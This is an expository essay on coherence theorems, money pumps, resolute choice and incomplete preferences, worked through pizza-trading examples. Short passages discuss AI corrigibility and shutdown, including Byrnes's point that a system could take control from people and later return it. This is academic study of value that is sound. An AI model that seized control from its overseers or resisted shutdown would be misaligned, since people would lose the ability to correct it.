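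This reply answers the objection that coherence has no content, but it does not show that any given agent cares mainly about distant outcomes. In the discussion of the theorem, one reader pointed out that coherence theorems usually derive a utility function from preferences, whereas this one starts with utilities over outcomes. The same reader asked why anyone should expect a highly capable AI system to belong to the restricted class of agents that the theorem describes. Wentworth and Lorell argue only that if a system makes and carries out long-term plans, it must behave roughly as if it maximised some utility function over distant outcomes. The theorem cannot show whether people will build such a system.

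The objection is also weaker if early rewards are known to be small. If nothing that happens during trading can matter to David by more than 0.2 in total, refusing mushroom with three rounds left is still a mistake, because he loses 0.971 on average. The theorem can allow for small rewards too. If the early rewards on any two routes differ by at most ε, an arrow from X to Y means that *u*(X) ≥ *u*(Y) − ε, and two contradictory choices mean that the utilities of X and Y are within ε of each other. If David dislikes swapping pizzas by 0.2, he can be right to always keep the pizza he has, but only if no two pizzas differ in utility by more than 0.2. Wentworth and Lorell make a similar adjustment for agents that are only approximately optimal.

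Grace gives Shah a different reply, arguing that an outsider who can make sense of an agent's behaviour has not shown that the agent is coherent, because coherence depends on what the agent actually prefers and believes. In one of her examples, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week and upgrades it to one with morning classes for $7. It then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays $6 for less than she originally had for $5. The program might have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, but if it wants her to have a good membership and more money, it has reason to change how it chooses.

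Grace's reply works for agents that store values, because someone who can inspect the table and knows what the agent wants can tell whether an entry is an error. David's entry of 1.5 is an error if he doesn't mind holding a mushroom pizza, but correct if he dislikes holding one by the right amount at the right time. Grace claims only that incoherent agents, and the people who make them, have an incentive to correct the incoherence. That incentive may be weak, since humans have remained incoherent in some respects for hundreds of thousands of years.

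### Agents that care how they act

Steven Byrnes objects that many agents care about distant outcomes and other things at once. In *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021), he discusses a restaurant customer who repeatedly pays a cent to swap one pizza for another, cycling through the same pizzas. This looks self-defeating if the customer cares about which pizza he eats. But he may just enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen, in which case the swaps are worth the money to him. In a comment on Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Byrnes gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to act with honour all the time. He thinks the post wrongly suggests that an agent either pursues a long-term goal coherently or is as uninteresting as a rock.

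The Bellman equation can accommodate Bob's sense of honour because it has a term for rewards along the way. His honour is a problem for the theorem only if it can take any form, and it usually won't. Suppose David has a mushroom pizza and three rounds left, and can get a sausage pizza at any time by lying to the restaurant. Lying carries a penalty of 1.5 whenever he does it. If he lies at once, he gets 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. If he waits, and lies at the end only if no vegetarian has come, he can expect 4 − 1.5(0.7)³ = 3.49. With a penalty above 3 he would never lie, and mushroom would be worth 2.971 as before. As long as the penalty is fixed and positive, he should never lie while rounds remain. If he does, either he has made a mistake or the penalty changes from round to round. An observer can therefore still find incoherence in an agent that cares how it acts, provided they know something about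 the form its concerns take.

Byrnes is mainly interested in *corrigible* AI systems, which allow people to switch them off or change their goals. He sketches a system that scores each plan on the final number of paperclips and on whether humans remain in control throughout. He argues that no ranking of final states can express the second requirement, because a system could take control from people and return it later. He concedes that his system would make fewer paperclips than one that scored plans on paperclips alone. He also sees good reasons to expect powerful AI systems to have preferences about the distant future, but argues that they could have other preferences too.

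### Lotteries that resolve late

Coherent values must therefore satisfy the Bellman equation, but this does not settle whether they have the other properties of utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the four axioms about preferences between lotteries on which expected utility theory usually rests. *Completeness* means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and *transitivity* means that its preferences do not go in circles. *Continuity* rules out jumps in preference when probabilities change slightly. *Independence* means that if the agent prefers one lottery to another, it still does after mixing each of them with the same third lottery in the same proportion.

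At any one time, a value function gives every option a number, and numbers always form a complete and transitive order. David can therefore rank all the pizzas by value in every round, although the ranking may change between rounds. But independence can fail if he has to choose before he learns a lottery's outcome.

Suppose a pizza is on its way to David in a closed box, and he has to go to one of two markets before he can open it. Traders at one market will swap mushroom for sausage, and traders at the other will swap anchovy for sausage. If he knows which pizza is in the box, he can go to the right market and get sausage, which is worth 4 to him. If mushroom and anchovy are equally likely, he has to guess. At the mushroom market he ends up with either sausage or anchovy, which is worth 3, so he can expect (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5. At the anchovy market he ends up with either sausage or mushroom,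 which is worth 1, so he can expect only (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. The box is therefore worth 3.5, which is less than either pizza would be worth if he knew he was getting it.

| Probability of mushroom | At the mushroom market | At the anchovy market | Value of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

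This breaks independence. If David has to pay a fee worth 0.1 to him for a mushroom pizza, the pizza is worth 3.9, so he prefers a free anchovy pizza. Suppose he instead chooses between two closed boxes, each with an even chance of containing one of these options or a free mushroom pizza. The box that might contain anchovy is worth 3.5. The other certainly contains mushroom, with an even chance of the fee, so he goes to the mushroom market and can expect 3.95. His preference has reversed, although both options were mixed with the same thing in the same proportion. Continuity still holds, because the value of a box never jumps as the probability changes, though it can have a kink, as it does at 0.25.

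Uncertainty of this kind can lower an option's value below the average, but never raise it above. The expected result of the best plan for a mixture of two lotteries is the average of that plan's results for each lottery, weighted by their shares in the mixture. For each lottery alone, David could do at least as well with a plan made for it. So the mixture is worth at most the weighted average of the two lotteries' values, and equals that average only if a single plan is best for both. If one market took both mushroom and anchovy, for example, the box would be worth 4 whatever its contents.

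Economists call David's preferences between boxes *induced* because they come from a later choice, here between markets. Machina (1984) studied such preferences in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, using a generalised form of expected utility analysis. Kraus and Sagi (1999) likewise treat induced preferences as non-linear in *Inter-Temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, meaning that the value of a mixture need not be the average of the values of its parts.

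David is not irrational to break the independence axiom. Etchart (2002) notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern static choices, where the agent makes every decision before any uncertainty resolves. David's complete plans fit this description. "Take the box to the mushroom market" gives him an even chance of eating sausage or anchovy, and he ranks such plans by expected utility, which satisfies independence. His preferences violate independence only when they are described as preferences over boxes, leaving out the choice of market. The Bellman equation does not require independence there either, because the closed box is a separate state, with a value of 3.5, rather than a mixture of the states "has mushroom" and "has anchovy". If David opened the box before choosing a market, it would be worth the average of those two states' values, which is 4. Looking inside is therefore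 worth 0.5 to him, so a trader who charges him 0.4 to do it is not exploiting him.

An agent might also want to know early for its own sake. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, set out axioms for people who distinguish between lotteries by when they resolve, and found that no single utility function on the payoffs can represent their choices. Suppose David will get either sausage or cheese tomorrow, with equal probability, and has nothing to decide in the meantime. One has a utility of 4 for him and the other 0. His expected utility is 2 whether he finds out tonight or tomorrow, so if he ranks his evenings by expected utility alone, he doesn't care when he finds out. But if he ranks them by the average square of the expected utility he will have at bedtime, finding out tonight gives him (16 + 0)/2 = 8 and waiting gives him 2² = 4, so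 he wants to know tonight. If he used the square root instead, he would get 1 from finding out and 1.41 from waiting, so he would rather wait.

An agent with such tastes can still plan backwards, as long as it applies the square or the square root at the right stage. *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming* (Kreps and Porteus, 1979) extended the theory from lotteries to sequential decisions and their value functions.

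Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, distinguish this purely psychological preference about when to learn what one will consume from the planning value of learning one's income early. David wants to look inside the box because it helps him plan. Someone who sees him pay for early news but does not know about the markets may conclude that he dislikes suspense. In *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and induced preferences*, Kreps and Porteus (1979) show how the preferences in their earlier model could arise from choices like David's. An observer could find out which motive David has by closing one of the markets. If he only wants to plan, he will stop paying to look inside the box, because he will go to the other market whatever the box contains.

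## Money pumps against agents that plan ahead

If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A at a single time, no value function fits its choices. The agent may not mind, so anyone who calls these preferences a defect has to show what the agent loses by them, usually by building a money pump. The simplest pump works only on agents that never look ahead. Later versions also work on agents that do, but philosophers disagree about what they prove.

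### The standard pump

*Money-Pump Arguments* opens with the oldest example, from 1955. A candidate for a university post has contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. The dean also has contract B, an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the extra prestige matters more to her than $500 in salary. But she prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more. The dean lets her swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and charges $20 for each swap. She ends up with contract A again and $60 less.

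Preferences can form a cycle for ordinary reasons. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so in each of those pairs she prefers less sugar for her health. But she can tell one lump from three, and she prefers the taste of three. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), considers an agent that compares two options in many respects and prefers whichever is better in most of them. With a hundred options and a hundred respects, each option can beat the one before it in 99 respects, and the first can also beat the last in 99.

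The dean needs only one payment, so in later versions of the pump the dean charges only for the last swap. Let A− be contract A minus that payment. If the payment is small enough, the candidate prefers A− to B, and she still prefers C to A−.

The pump depends on her treating each trade as her last. When she swaps C for B, she compares them as if she were going to keep B, although she will soon exchange it for A−. The myopic David makes the same mistake. When she chooses a plan at the start, she has to ask whether she will carry it out, as well as whether its result is acceptable. She might plan to make two swaps and stop at B, but once she had B she would want A− and take it.

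The dean may also be relying on surprise, which Gustafsson rules out by requiring that the agent have advance knowledge. Gustafsson adds that the exploiter must know nothing the agent doesn't, since losing money to someone better informed isn't necessarily irrational.

### Stopping the pump by looking ahead

If the dean tells the candidate about all three swaps beforehand, and talks end as soon as she refuses one, she can work backwards from the last offer. At the third offer, she would swap B for A−. At the second, accepting would therefore lead to A− and refusing would leave her with C, so she would refuse. At the first, accepting leads to C and refusing leaves her with A, so she accepts. She makes only the first swap, which is free, and ends up with C.

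The candidate can do this without a value function. David could give each state a number, but she can only predict where each choice leads and compare two results at a time. That is enough here because she never has more than two results to compare.

Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that a person who sees what is in store for her can refuse to trade, and Edward McClennen agreed in 1990 that the pump catches only short-sighted agents. Rabinowicz, who said much the same in 1995, reports that this objection made the money-pump argument unpopular. In the autumn of 1997, he found a pump that works on agents who plan backwards.

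### A dean who does not give up

In Rabinowicz's version, the talks continue after a refusal. The dean makes three offers in all, and if the candidate refuses one, he repeats it. His offer depends only on the contract she has: he offers C if she has A, B if she has C, and A− if she has B. The table works backwards from the last offer.

| Offers left | Contract she has | Offer | If she accepts, she ends with | If she refuses, she ends with | Choice |
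|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | A− | A− | B | Accept |
| 1 | C | B | B | C | Accept |
| 1 | A | C | C | A | Accept |
| 2 | C | B | A− | B | Accept |
| 2 | A | C | B | C | Accept |
| 3 | A | C | A− | B | Accept |

Suppose she holds contract C with two offers left. If she accepts the next offer, she gets B and then swaps it for A−. If she refuses, she still has C at the last offer and swaps it for B. She prefers A− to B, so she accepts. At the start she faces the same two outcomes, so she accepts all three offers and pays to end up with the contract she started with. In the standard pump she could stop at C by refusing the next offer, but here she gets the same offer again if she refuses.

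The weak point of this pump is the row with two offers left and contract A. The candidate gets there only by refusing the first offer, which backward induction says is irrational, and it is unclear why she should expect to act rationally after that. The same problem arises if accepting the first offer is the mistake. *Money-Pump Arguments* works through such a case. Suppose she expects that, if she accepted the first offer, she would then blunder by refusing B twice and end up with C. Refusing the first offer would lead to B, which she prefers, so she should refuse. Accepting is then irrational, so she expects to blunder only after an irrational choice. Her expectations are consistent, and she never pays the dean anything. Backward induction rules them out only by assuming that she would still trust herself to choose rationally after a mistake.

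Rabinowicz's pump supports the claim that people with cyclic preferences can lose money in this way, but he doesn't think it settles whether this makes their preferences irrational. He compares the pump with a series of bets that a persistent bookmaker can use against people who don't now trust the beliefs they expect to have later, and he uses the comparison to question whether a person who can lose money like this must be irrational.

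### Paying at the first offer

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found a simpler pump that avoids the problem of trust. The candidate again starts with A, but now the talks end when she accepts an offer. The dean first offers A−, so she can pay him to end the talks. If she refuses, he offers B for A, and if she refuses that too, he offers C for A.

At the last offer, she would take C, which she prefers to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave her with C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. Refusing the first offer would then leave her with B, and she prefers A− to B, so she accepts A− and pays the dean for the contract she already has.

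This decision problem is *BI-terminating*, which means that at every point the choice recommended by backward induction ends the problem. The candidate therefore never has to trust herself after a mistake, as a proof by contradiction shows:

1. Suppose that refusing the first offer is rational. Then she is still rational at the second offer, and she still trusts herself to make any later choice that she can reach rationally.
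2. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. Then she would expect to take C at the third. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer is not rational after all, and she would take B.
3. Refusing the first offer therefore leads to B. Since she prefers A−, refusing it is not rational either, which contradicts the first step.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that no such proof works for the pump with repeated offers. The recommended path in that pump includes three acceptances in a row, and if the first might be irrational, there is no guarantee of how the agent would choose afterward.

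The new pump also works for longer cycles, since the dean can add one offer for each further contract. The dean can even take a large sum if the agent would always pay one cent more for the contract she prefers, whatever she has already paid. The dean could then start by asking for $1,000,000.02 to go away, and the agent would pay because each later offer looks slightly worse than the one before it. Few people would keep such preferences over so large a range of payments, but the argument doesn't depend on this, because paying any amount for contract A is a loss.

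Rabinowicz (2001) had come close to this in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*. In that paper, three swaps would take the candidate from A to B, then to C, and then to A with a bonus. She would refuse the last swap because she would rather keep C. Expecting this, she would refuse the second swap and keep B, so she refuses the first and keeps A. She misses the bonus but pays nothing, so nobody exploits her.

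Two other authors, Tom Dougherty and John Cantwell, tried to do without backward induction. Dougherty's agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C, and prefers to make each trade whatever it does about the others. This works only if the goods come in units and the agent wants an extra unit of each just as much however many it has. It also assumes that accepting one trade doesn't affect how the agent makes the next. In Cantwell's version, whatever the agent does first, it pays for something it could have had for free. But what it buys may be a better contract than the one it started with, so the exploiter may make no profit.

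One might still object that the candidate does nothing wrong by paying, since she can't make her later self refuse B and so keeping A isn't really open to her. Gustafsson agrees that her first choice is reasonable given her preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because they are why she can't count on herself to keep A.

### Circular trades without a mistake

In all these pumps, the agent's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last. An observer who sees only the trades can't check this, and may mistake sensible trading for a money pump.

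Suppose David has pepperoni with three rounds left and swaps it for mushroom. As before, a vegetarian with a sausage pizza comes by with probability 0.3 in each round. David also knows that a stallholder will pass only once, after the second round, and will trade him a pepperoni for a mushroom plus a fee worth 0.05 to him. There is a 49% chance that no vegetarian has come by then. In that case, mushroom is worth 1.9 and pepperoni less the fee is worth 1.95, so David swaps back, paying to recover a pizza he could have kept for free.

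| Policy | What David ends up with | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pepperoni | Pepperoni, 100% | 2 |
| Swap it for mushroom and don't swap back | Sausage, 65.7%; mushroom, 34.3% | 2.971 |
| Swap it for mushroom and swap back if two rounds bring no vegetarian | Sausage, 51%; pepperoni less the fee, 49% | 2.996 |

The policy that sometimes leads him back to the option he started with is worth about 3.00, while refusing the mushroom is worth 2. Over a hundred such evenings, he would pay the fee about 49 times and lose 2.45 in total, but he would get sausage about 51 times and gain 102.

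David ranks his prospects in the same order all evening, but the prospect that mushroom gives him changes between the two trades. With three rounds left, it gives him a 51% chance of sausage before the stallholder comes, and pepperoni less the fee otherwise. With one round left, it gives him only a 30% chance of sausage, and otherwise he eats the mushroom. He ranks mushroom with three rounds left first, then pepperoni, then pepperoni less the fee, and mushroom with one round left last. An observer who treated mushroom as the same thing in both trades would mistakenly infer that David has fixed preferences for mushroom over pepperoni, and for pepperoni less a fee over mushroom.

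David's trades also fall outside the definition of exploitation in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where an agent lets itself be exploited if it knowingly follows a plan whose overall prospect is what it would get by walking away, less a payment. David's plan differs because it includes a 51% chance of sausage. The earlier David, who judged later trades by utility alone, did fit the definition because he was certain to end up with pepperoni less a fee. The two Davids can make the same trades, so the trades alone don't show whether anything went wrong.

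There are two ways to correct the test. One is to compare values at a single time, by asking whether the agent would trade in a circle if it had to make all its choices at that moment, with the same offers still to come. The other is to compare whole policies, by asking whether the agent could have followed one that led to more terminal utility by its own standards. David passes both tests. The candidate fails both, because her preferences form a cycle at every moment and she ends up with A− when refusing every offer would have left her with A.

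The two tests can disagree if trading never ends. Gustafsson discusses an exploiter who makes an endless series of offers, each giving the agent more money. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has gained, but if it accepts every offer, it has to return everything and pay a penalty. Each trade looks like an improvement, and the agent's preference for more money contains no cycle, but accepting every offer is clearly worse than refusing the first. Gustafsson replies that an agent with foresight can't be rationally required to accept every offer, because if it expected to accept all the later ones, accepting the first would lead to the penalty. One has to compare whole policies here because no single trade is the mistake.

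### Sticking to a plan

McClennen's *resolute choice* is another way to escape the money pump. A resolute agent follows the plan it has adopted even where it would otherwise choose differently. The candidate could decide at the start to keep contract A and then refuse A−, B and C in turn, even though she prefers C to A when the dean offers it. She would end up with contract A and all her money.

Gustafsson objects that resolve sounds plausible only until someone explains how it is supposed to work. If the agent refuses C while still preferring it, she acts against everything she cares about, since a full description of the outcomes already includes all of that. Her plan was attractive because it saved her from paying for A, but at the last offer she is only choosing between C and A, and nobody is asking her to pay.

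Perhaps adopting the plan changes her preferences, so that she no longer wants C. But if she has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid losing money, the money-pump argument succeeds. Or perhaps the plan makes her unable to accept C, like Odysseus tied to the mast. But tying herself down is an extra option that the original problem did not contain. If that option is unattractive enough, she won't take it, and she faces the original problem again.

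She might also care about sticking to her plans, or about not being the victim of a money pump. McClennen once described this as a second-order preference, but it makes more sense to include it in the outcomes. At the last offer she would then choose between keeping A as planned and taking C in breach of the plan. Gustafsson thinks it irrational to care about a plan for its own sake once the reasons for adopting it have gone, or to care about a loss that she can no longer avoid. He accepts that the past can matter in other ways. In Machina's example, a mother flips a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. She had no preference between the children before the flip, but afterwards she wants to follow the result. She cares about fairness, so a child getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from the same child getting it unfairly.

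This is the least secure part of Gustafsson's case because it restricts what people may want, which, as he acknowledges, goes beyond a purely formal theory of choice. Some people seem to care about carrying out their plans. But a motive like this could excuse almost any loss, so it needs separate evidence, for instance that the person also sticks to her plans at a loss when nobody is trying to exploit her.

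Arif Ahmed proposes a different safeguard, *self-regulation*. The agent avoids, where it can, any choice that might lead to a result it would not pick from the full list of results. The candidate would never pick A− from a list that included A, so she refuses to pay. But Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's proof still applies to her. If she is rational at the second offer, she will take B, which she likes less than A−.

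Rabinowicz grants that a resolute agent escapes his pump, but he denies that rationality requires resolve. He suggests that rationality in action concerns each choice as the agent makes it, rather than the whole series.

David doesn't need such resolve, because when he pays to swap his mushroom back, he does what he would have wanted from the start. Resolve would help him if he discounted inconsistently, as in Strotz's examples, because he would then be tempted to break his own plans.

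### Hammond's consequentialism

Comparing policies by expected terminal utility assumes that the agent should take averages. The pumps above do not support this assumption, because they involve only outcomes that are certain and show at most that preferences should not go in circles. Peter Hammond has argued since 1988 that expected utility follows from a more general principle. This principle, *consequentialism*, requires an agent's choices to depend only on the consequences it can reach, not on how the decision tree divides those choices into steps.

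Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates the argument in terms of regret. He borrows an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to pay $2,228.41 to have it with a radio, because the difference seems small next to the price of the car. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never pay $93.85 for a radio. Hammond is concerned with regret over a mistake the agent could have foreseen, not regret over bad luck.

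Hammond starts from an agent's choices between pairs of lotteries and asks whether some rule of behaviour would avoid predictably regrettable consequences in every finite decision tree. He proves that such a rule exists only if the agent's preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy both independence and the *sure-thing principle*. This principle says that if an agent prefers one act to another both when it knows that an event will happen and when it knows that it won't, it should also prefer that act when it doesn't know. Completeness follows from his definitions, because he counts an agent as indifferent between two options if it would regret neither, which rules out preferential gaps.

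The *Allais paradox* is an example of preferences that the result rules out. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, *a* and *b*, the first preference requires *a* > 0.89*a* + 0.10*b*, and so 0.11*a* > 0.10*b*. The second requires 0.10*b* > 0.11*a*, so no utilities satisfy both.

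### Are uncertain prospects ends or means?

In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Johanna Thoma disputes Hammond's argument using an agent called Frieda, who has these preferences. Someone will draw one of 100 tickets. If it is one of the first 89, Frieda gets nothing. If it is one of the other 11, she can choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of those 11 tickets. Before the draw, she prefers the gamble, because it gives her a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. But if one of those 11 tickets is drawn, she will prefer the certain million.

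Now suppose Frieda can pay a small fee to bind herself in advance to take the gamble. She knows what she would otherwise do, so she pays. She could have taken the same gamble later for free, so whichever ticket comes up, she is worse off by the fee. This looks like a money pump, and many philosophers have concluded that Frieda's preferences are irrational.

Thoma argues that this conclusion depends on treating Frieda's preferences between gambles in two incompatible ways. Suppose that uncertain prospects are among her ends, so that she values certainty in itself. If she should act at each moment on her preference between the prospects still open to her, she does nothing wrong by taking the million. If she should act on her preference between the prospects she had at the start, she should take the gamble, and then rationality does not require her to follow her current preference. Hammond needs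 both requirements, but each is plausible only on a different view of what her ends are. Treating prospects as ends also permits too much, because an agent with a strong enough desire for certainty could rationally choose something that is worse for it whatever happens.

Now suppose that Frieda values outcomes as ends and prospects only as means. Paying the fee is then clearly a mistake, because it gives her a worse outcome with every ticket. But she can avoid paying without changing her preferences. If her preference for the certain million is only one acceptable attitude to risk, she may act against it and take the gamble. Thoma's example is the Cookie Monster, who cares only about how many cookies he eats and can either have 40 or toss a fair coin for 100. Thoma sees nothing in the monster's love of cookies that makes either choice irrational.

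McClennen's resolute agents would take the gamble, and Gustafsson would call that irrational. McClennen and Gustafsson disagree about how far an agent's preferences between prospects should determine its choices. Gustafsson holds that if the outcomes include everything an agent cares about, its preferences between prospects reflect everything it cares about, so it should follow them. Thoma holds that an agent that cares only about outcomes can prefer one gamble to another without being bound to act on that preference every time.

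An agent that maximises expected utility does not face Frieda's problem. If it prefers the certain million when it gets to choose, then *a* > (10/11)*b*. The chance of reaching that choice is 0.11, and multiplying both sides by 0.11 gives 0.11*a* > 0.10*b*, so it already had the same preference at the start. Backward induction with a value function also carries each later comparison back to the start without reversing it. David therefore satisfies both of Hammond's requirements and would never pay to bind himself in this way.

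Thoma accepts that such preferences are one good way to avoid sure losses but denies that they are the only way. Her objection succeeds against the claim that anyone who pursues their ends well must maximise expected utility. It gives less support to Frieda's position, since Frieda still has to act against one of her own preferences at the right moment. Hammond's theorem shows that no agent with Frieda's preferences can both always follow them and ignore the shape of the tree, but it does not settle which of the two she should give up.

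Frieda's case involves chance, unlike the dean's. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, extends the objection to cyclic preferences by looking at the more basic desires behind them, such as the candidate's desire for prestige and money. Judged by those desires, paying for a contract she already had is often irrational. But the candidate could avoid paying by acting against her preferences at one crucial offer, or by briefly changing them, and still keep her cyclic preferences for the rest of her life. Thoma concludes that only agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable over time and across situations have to give up cyclic preferences.

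## Incomplete preferences once values replace utilities

The dean's pumps work on an agent whose preferences are circular. John and David, as a pair, never trade in a circle, but their vetoes leave them with no joint preference between anchovy and either mushroom or pepperoni. Wentworth first argued that an agent like this loses nothing by its missing preferences, but later argued that it does lose something. His later argument compares pizzas by their utility, so it has to change if the diners can trade a pizza onward.

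### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth describes an agent that will not swap pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent agent would make either swap if it were free. Nobody can pump money out of the agent, since it never pays for a series of trades that leaves it with what it started with. Wentworth proposes treating it as a committee of *subagents*, each with its own utility function and a veto over any trade that would make it worse off.

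A committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The agent prefers one option to another only if every member ranks it higher, and the smallest number of members that can reproduce the agent's preferences this way is called the *order dimension*. The pizza table needs two rankings, John's and David's, because no single utility function fits their joint preferences.

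Wentworth had financial markets in mind. Markets are hard to exploit, but in general no single utility function describes a market's behaviour, because it depends on which traders have become rich. Two markets with the same prices can therefore hold different portfolios. He also conjectured that humans behave more like a committee than like a single utility maximiser.

Four years later, Wentworth had changed his mind. Nate Soares had persuaded him that the earlier model left out contracts, and that subagents who can sign contracts with one another will fill in the missing preferences. Wentworth and Lorell set out this argument in *Why Not Subagents?*

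### The contract

The argument applies to preferences that are *strongly incomplete*, meaning that the agent prefers one option to a second but has no preference between a third option and either of them. John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, and anchovy is the third option. Under the contract, John gives up his veto on swapping mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on swapping anchovy for pepperoni. Together, the two swaps replace mushroom with pepperoni, which both prefer.

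This can go wrong if one kind of offer is more common than the other. Suppose the two men sign before they know whether they will start the evening with mushroom or anchovy. The two are equally likely, and the men will get at most one offer. If they have mushroom, there is a 20% chance that someone offers them anchovy. If they have anchovy, there is a 60% chance that someone offers them pepperoni.

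| Contract | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John expects | David expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 40% | 30% | 30% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| John gives up his, David gives up his with probability 1/3 | 40% | 50% | 10% | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The plain contract leaves David 0.1 worse off, because he loses anchovy more often than he gains it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by having a random draw decide, as soon as the men sign, whether David's concession applies. With the probability set at one third, anchovy is as common as it was without the contract. The only change is that 10% of evenings end with pepperoni instead of mushroom, so both men gain 0.1.

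The same method works for other offer rates. Anchovy becomes more common as John's probability of giving up his veto rises, and less common as David's does. If both probabilities are 1 and anchovy is now too rare, the men can lower David's until anchovy is back at its original frequency. If it is too common, they can lower John's. Anchovy's frequency changes continuously with each probability, so they can always match the original exactly. If nobody ever offers anchovy for mushroom, the contract can't help, but in that case the men lose nothing by lacking the preference.

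Preferences that are not strongly incomplete behave like a utility function. We can group options if the agent has no preference between them. Without strong incompleteness, an agent that prefers one member of a group to one member of another must prefer every member of the first group to every member of the second. The groups therefore form a single ranking, and numbering the groups in that order gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences has an incentive to complete them, and that only utility maximisers have no such incentive. They assume that the subagents can make any contract, that bargaining doesn't break down and that everyone has the same beliefs about future offers. If John and David disagree about the offers, there may be no probability that both find attractive, although they could then also bet with each other.

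### From utilities to values

Wentworth and Lorell admit that their diners look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, which they call inconsistent myopia. To fix this, they propose replacing each diner's utilities with his value function. They expect the argument to "mostly carry over", with values that depend on time, but do not work it through.

The earlier vegetarians, who have a 0.3 chance of offering sausage for mushroom in each round, can serve as a test. With *n* rounds left, mushroom is worth 4 − 2(0.7)ⁿ to John and 4 − 3(0.7)ⁿ to David. Nobody offers anything for pepperoni or anchovy, so pepperoni stays at 3 for John and 2 for David, and anchovy stays at 1 for John and 3 for David.

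| Rounds left | Mushroom's value to John | Mushroom's value to David | What both prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | Pepperoni to mushroom |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1.9 | Pepperoni to mushroom |
| 2 | 3.02 | 2.53 | Mushroom to pepperoni |
| 3 | 3.314 | 2.971 | Mushroom to pepperoni |
| 4 | 3.520 | 3.280 | Mushroom to pepperoni and to anchovy |

With zero rounds or one round left, the preferences have the same pattern as before, and the original contract still helps. With two or three rounds left, the preferences are still strongly incomplete, because David prefers anchovy to mushroom and John does not. But both men now prefer mushroom to pepperoni, so the original contract would make them worse off by turning mushroom into pepperoni. If it did this on 10% of evenings, it would lower John's value by 0.002 and David's by 0.053 with two rounds left, and by 0.031 and 0.097 with three. The men now need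 the reverse contract, in which John lets through swaps of pepperoni for anchovy and David lets through swaps of anchovy for mushroom.

From four rounds on, David also prefers mushroom to anchovy. The only gap left is between pepperoni and anchovy, and both men rank every other pizza the same way relative to these two. Strong incompleteness has ended, and a contract of this kind would gain them nothing. The original contract would even be unfair to David, because he would now refuse to swap mushroom for anchovy. John's concession would therefore have no effect, while David's would still lose him 1 whenever they swapped anchovy for pepperoni.

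The repair therefore works in this example only if the contract reverses direction between one round and two, and stops after three.

### How vetoes affect values

The table was easy to calculate because neither man ever vetoes sausage. In general, what a pizza is worth to John depends on which later swaps David will allow. Suppose that one round is left and that, in addition to the vegetarians, there is a 0.9 chance that someone will offer pepperoni in exchange for anchovy. If David will veto that swap, anchovy is worth 1 to John, so he prefers mushroom, which is worth 2.6. If David has given up his veto, anchovy is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 to John, so he prefers anchovy. Anchovy is then worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1 to David, which is also more than his 1.9 for mushroom. Both men now prefer anchovy, so David's concession has removed the disagreement that John's concession was supposed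 to settle.

Without a contract, the men can still work backwards. Their utilities determine their vetoes in the last round, those vetoes determine the values one round earlier, and so on. But a contract changes the vetoes, so the values the men used to draft it may be wrong once they sign. They first have to specify a joint policy, which is a rule for what the pair will do with every offer in every round. Then they can calculate what each man expects from it and compare it with other joint policies.

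If the men compare whole policies and can randomise between them, a standard result in welfare economics supports a version of Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion. If they can't improve a joint policy for one man without harming the other, that policy maximises some weighted sum of their expected utilities. Suppose they give David's utility twice the weight of John's. Pepperoni and anchovy each have a joint utility of 2.33, mushroom has 1.33 and sausage has 4. Mushroom's joint value is 2.13 with one round left and 2.69 with two, so the pair should swap pepperoni or anchovy for mushroom if at least two rounds remain. One utility function over final pizzas thus produces all the reversals in the schedule. The result doesn't determine the weights, which depend on how the men bargain, and some weights would leave one of them worse off than having no contract.

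### Thornley's reply

Elliott Thornley, the philosopher whose proposal for making AI systems easy to shut down prompted the post, replied in the comments. He agrees that Wentworth and Lorell's agent can miss a sure gain, but attributes this to its rule for choosing rather than its incomplete preferences.

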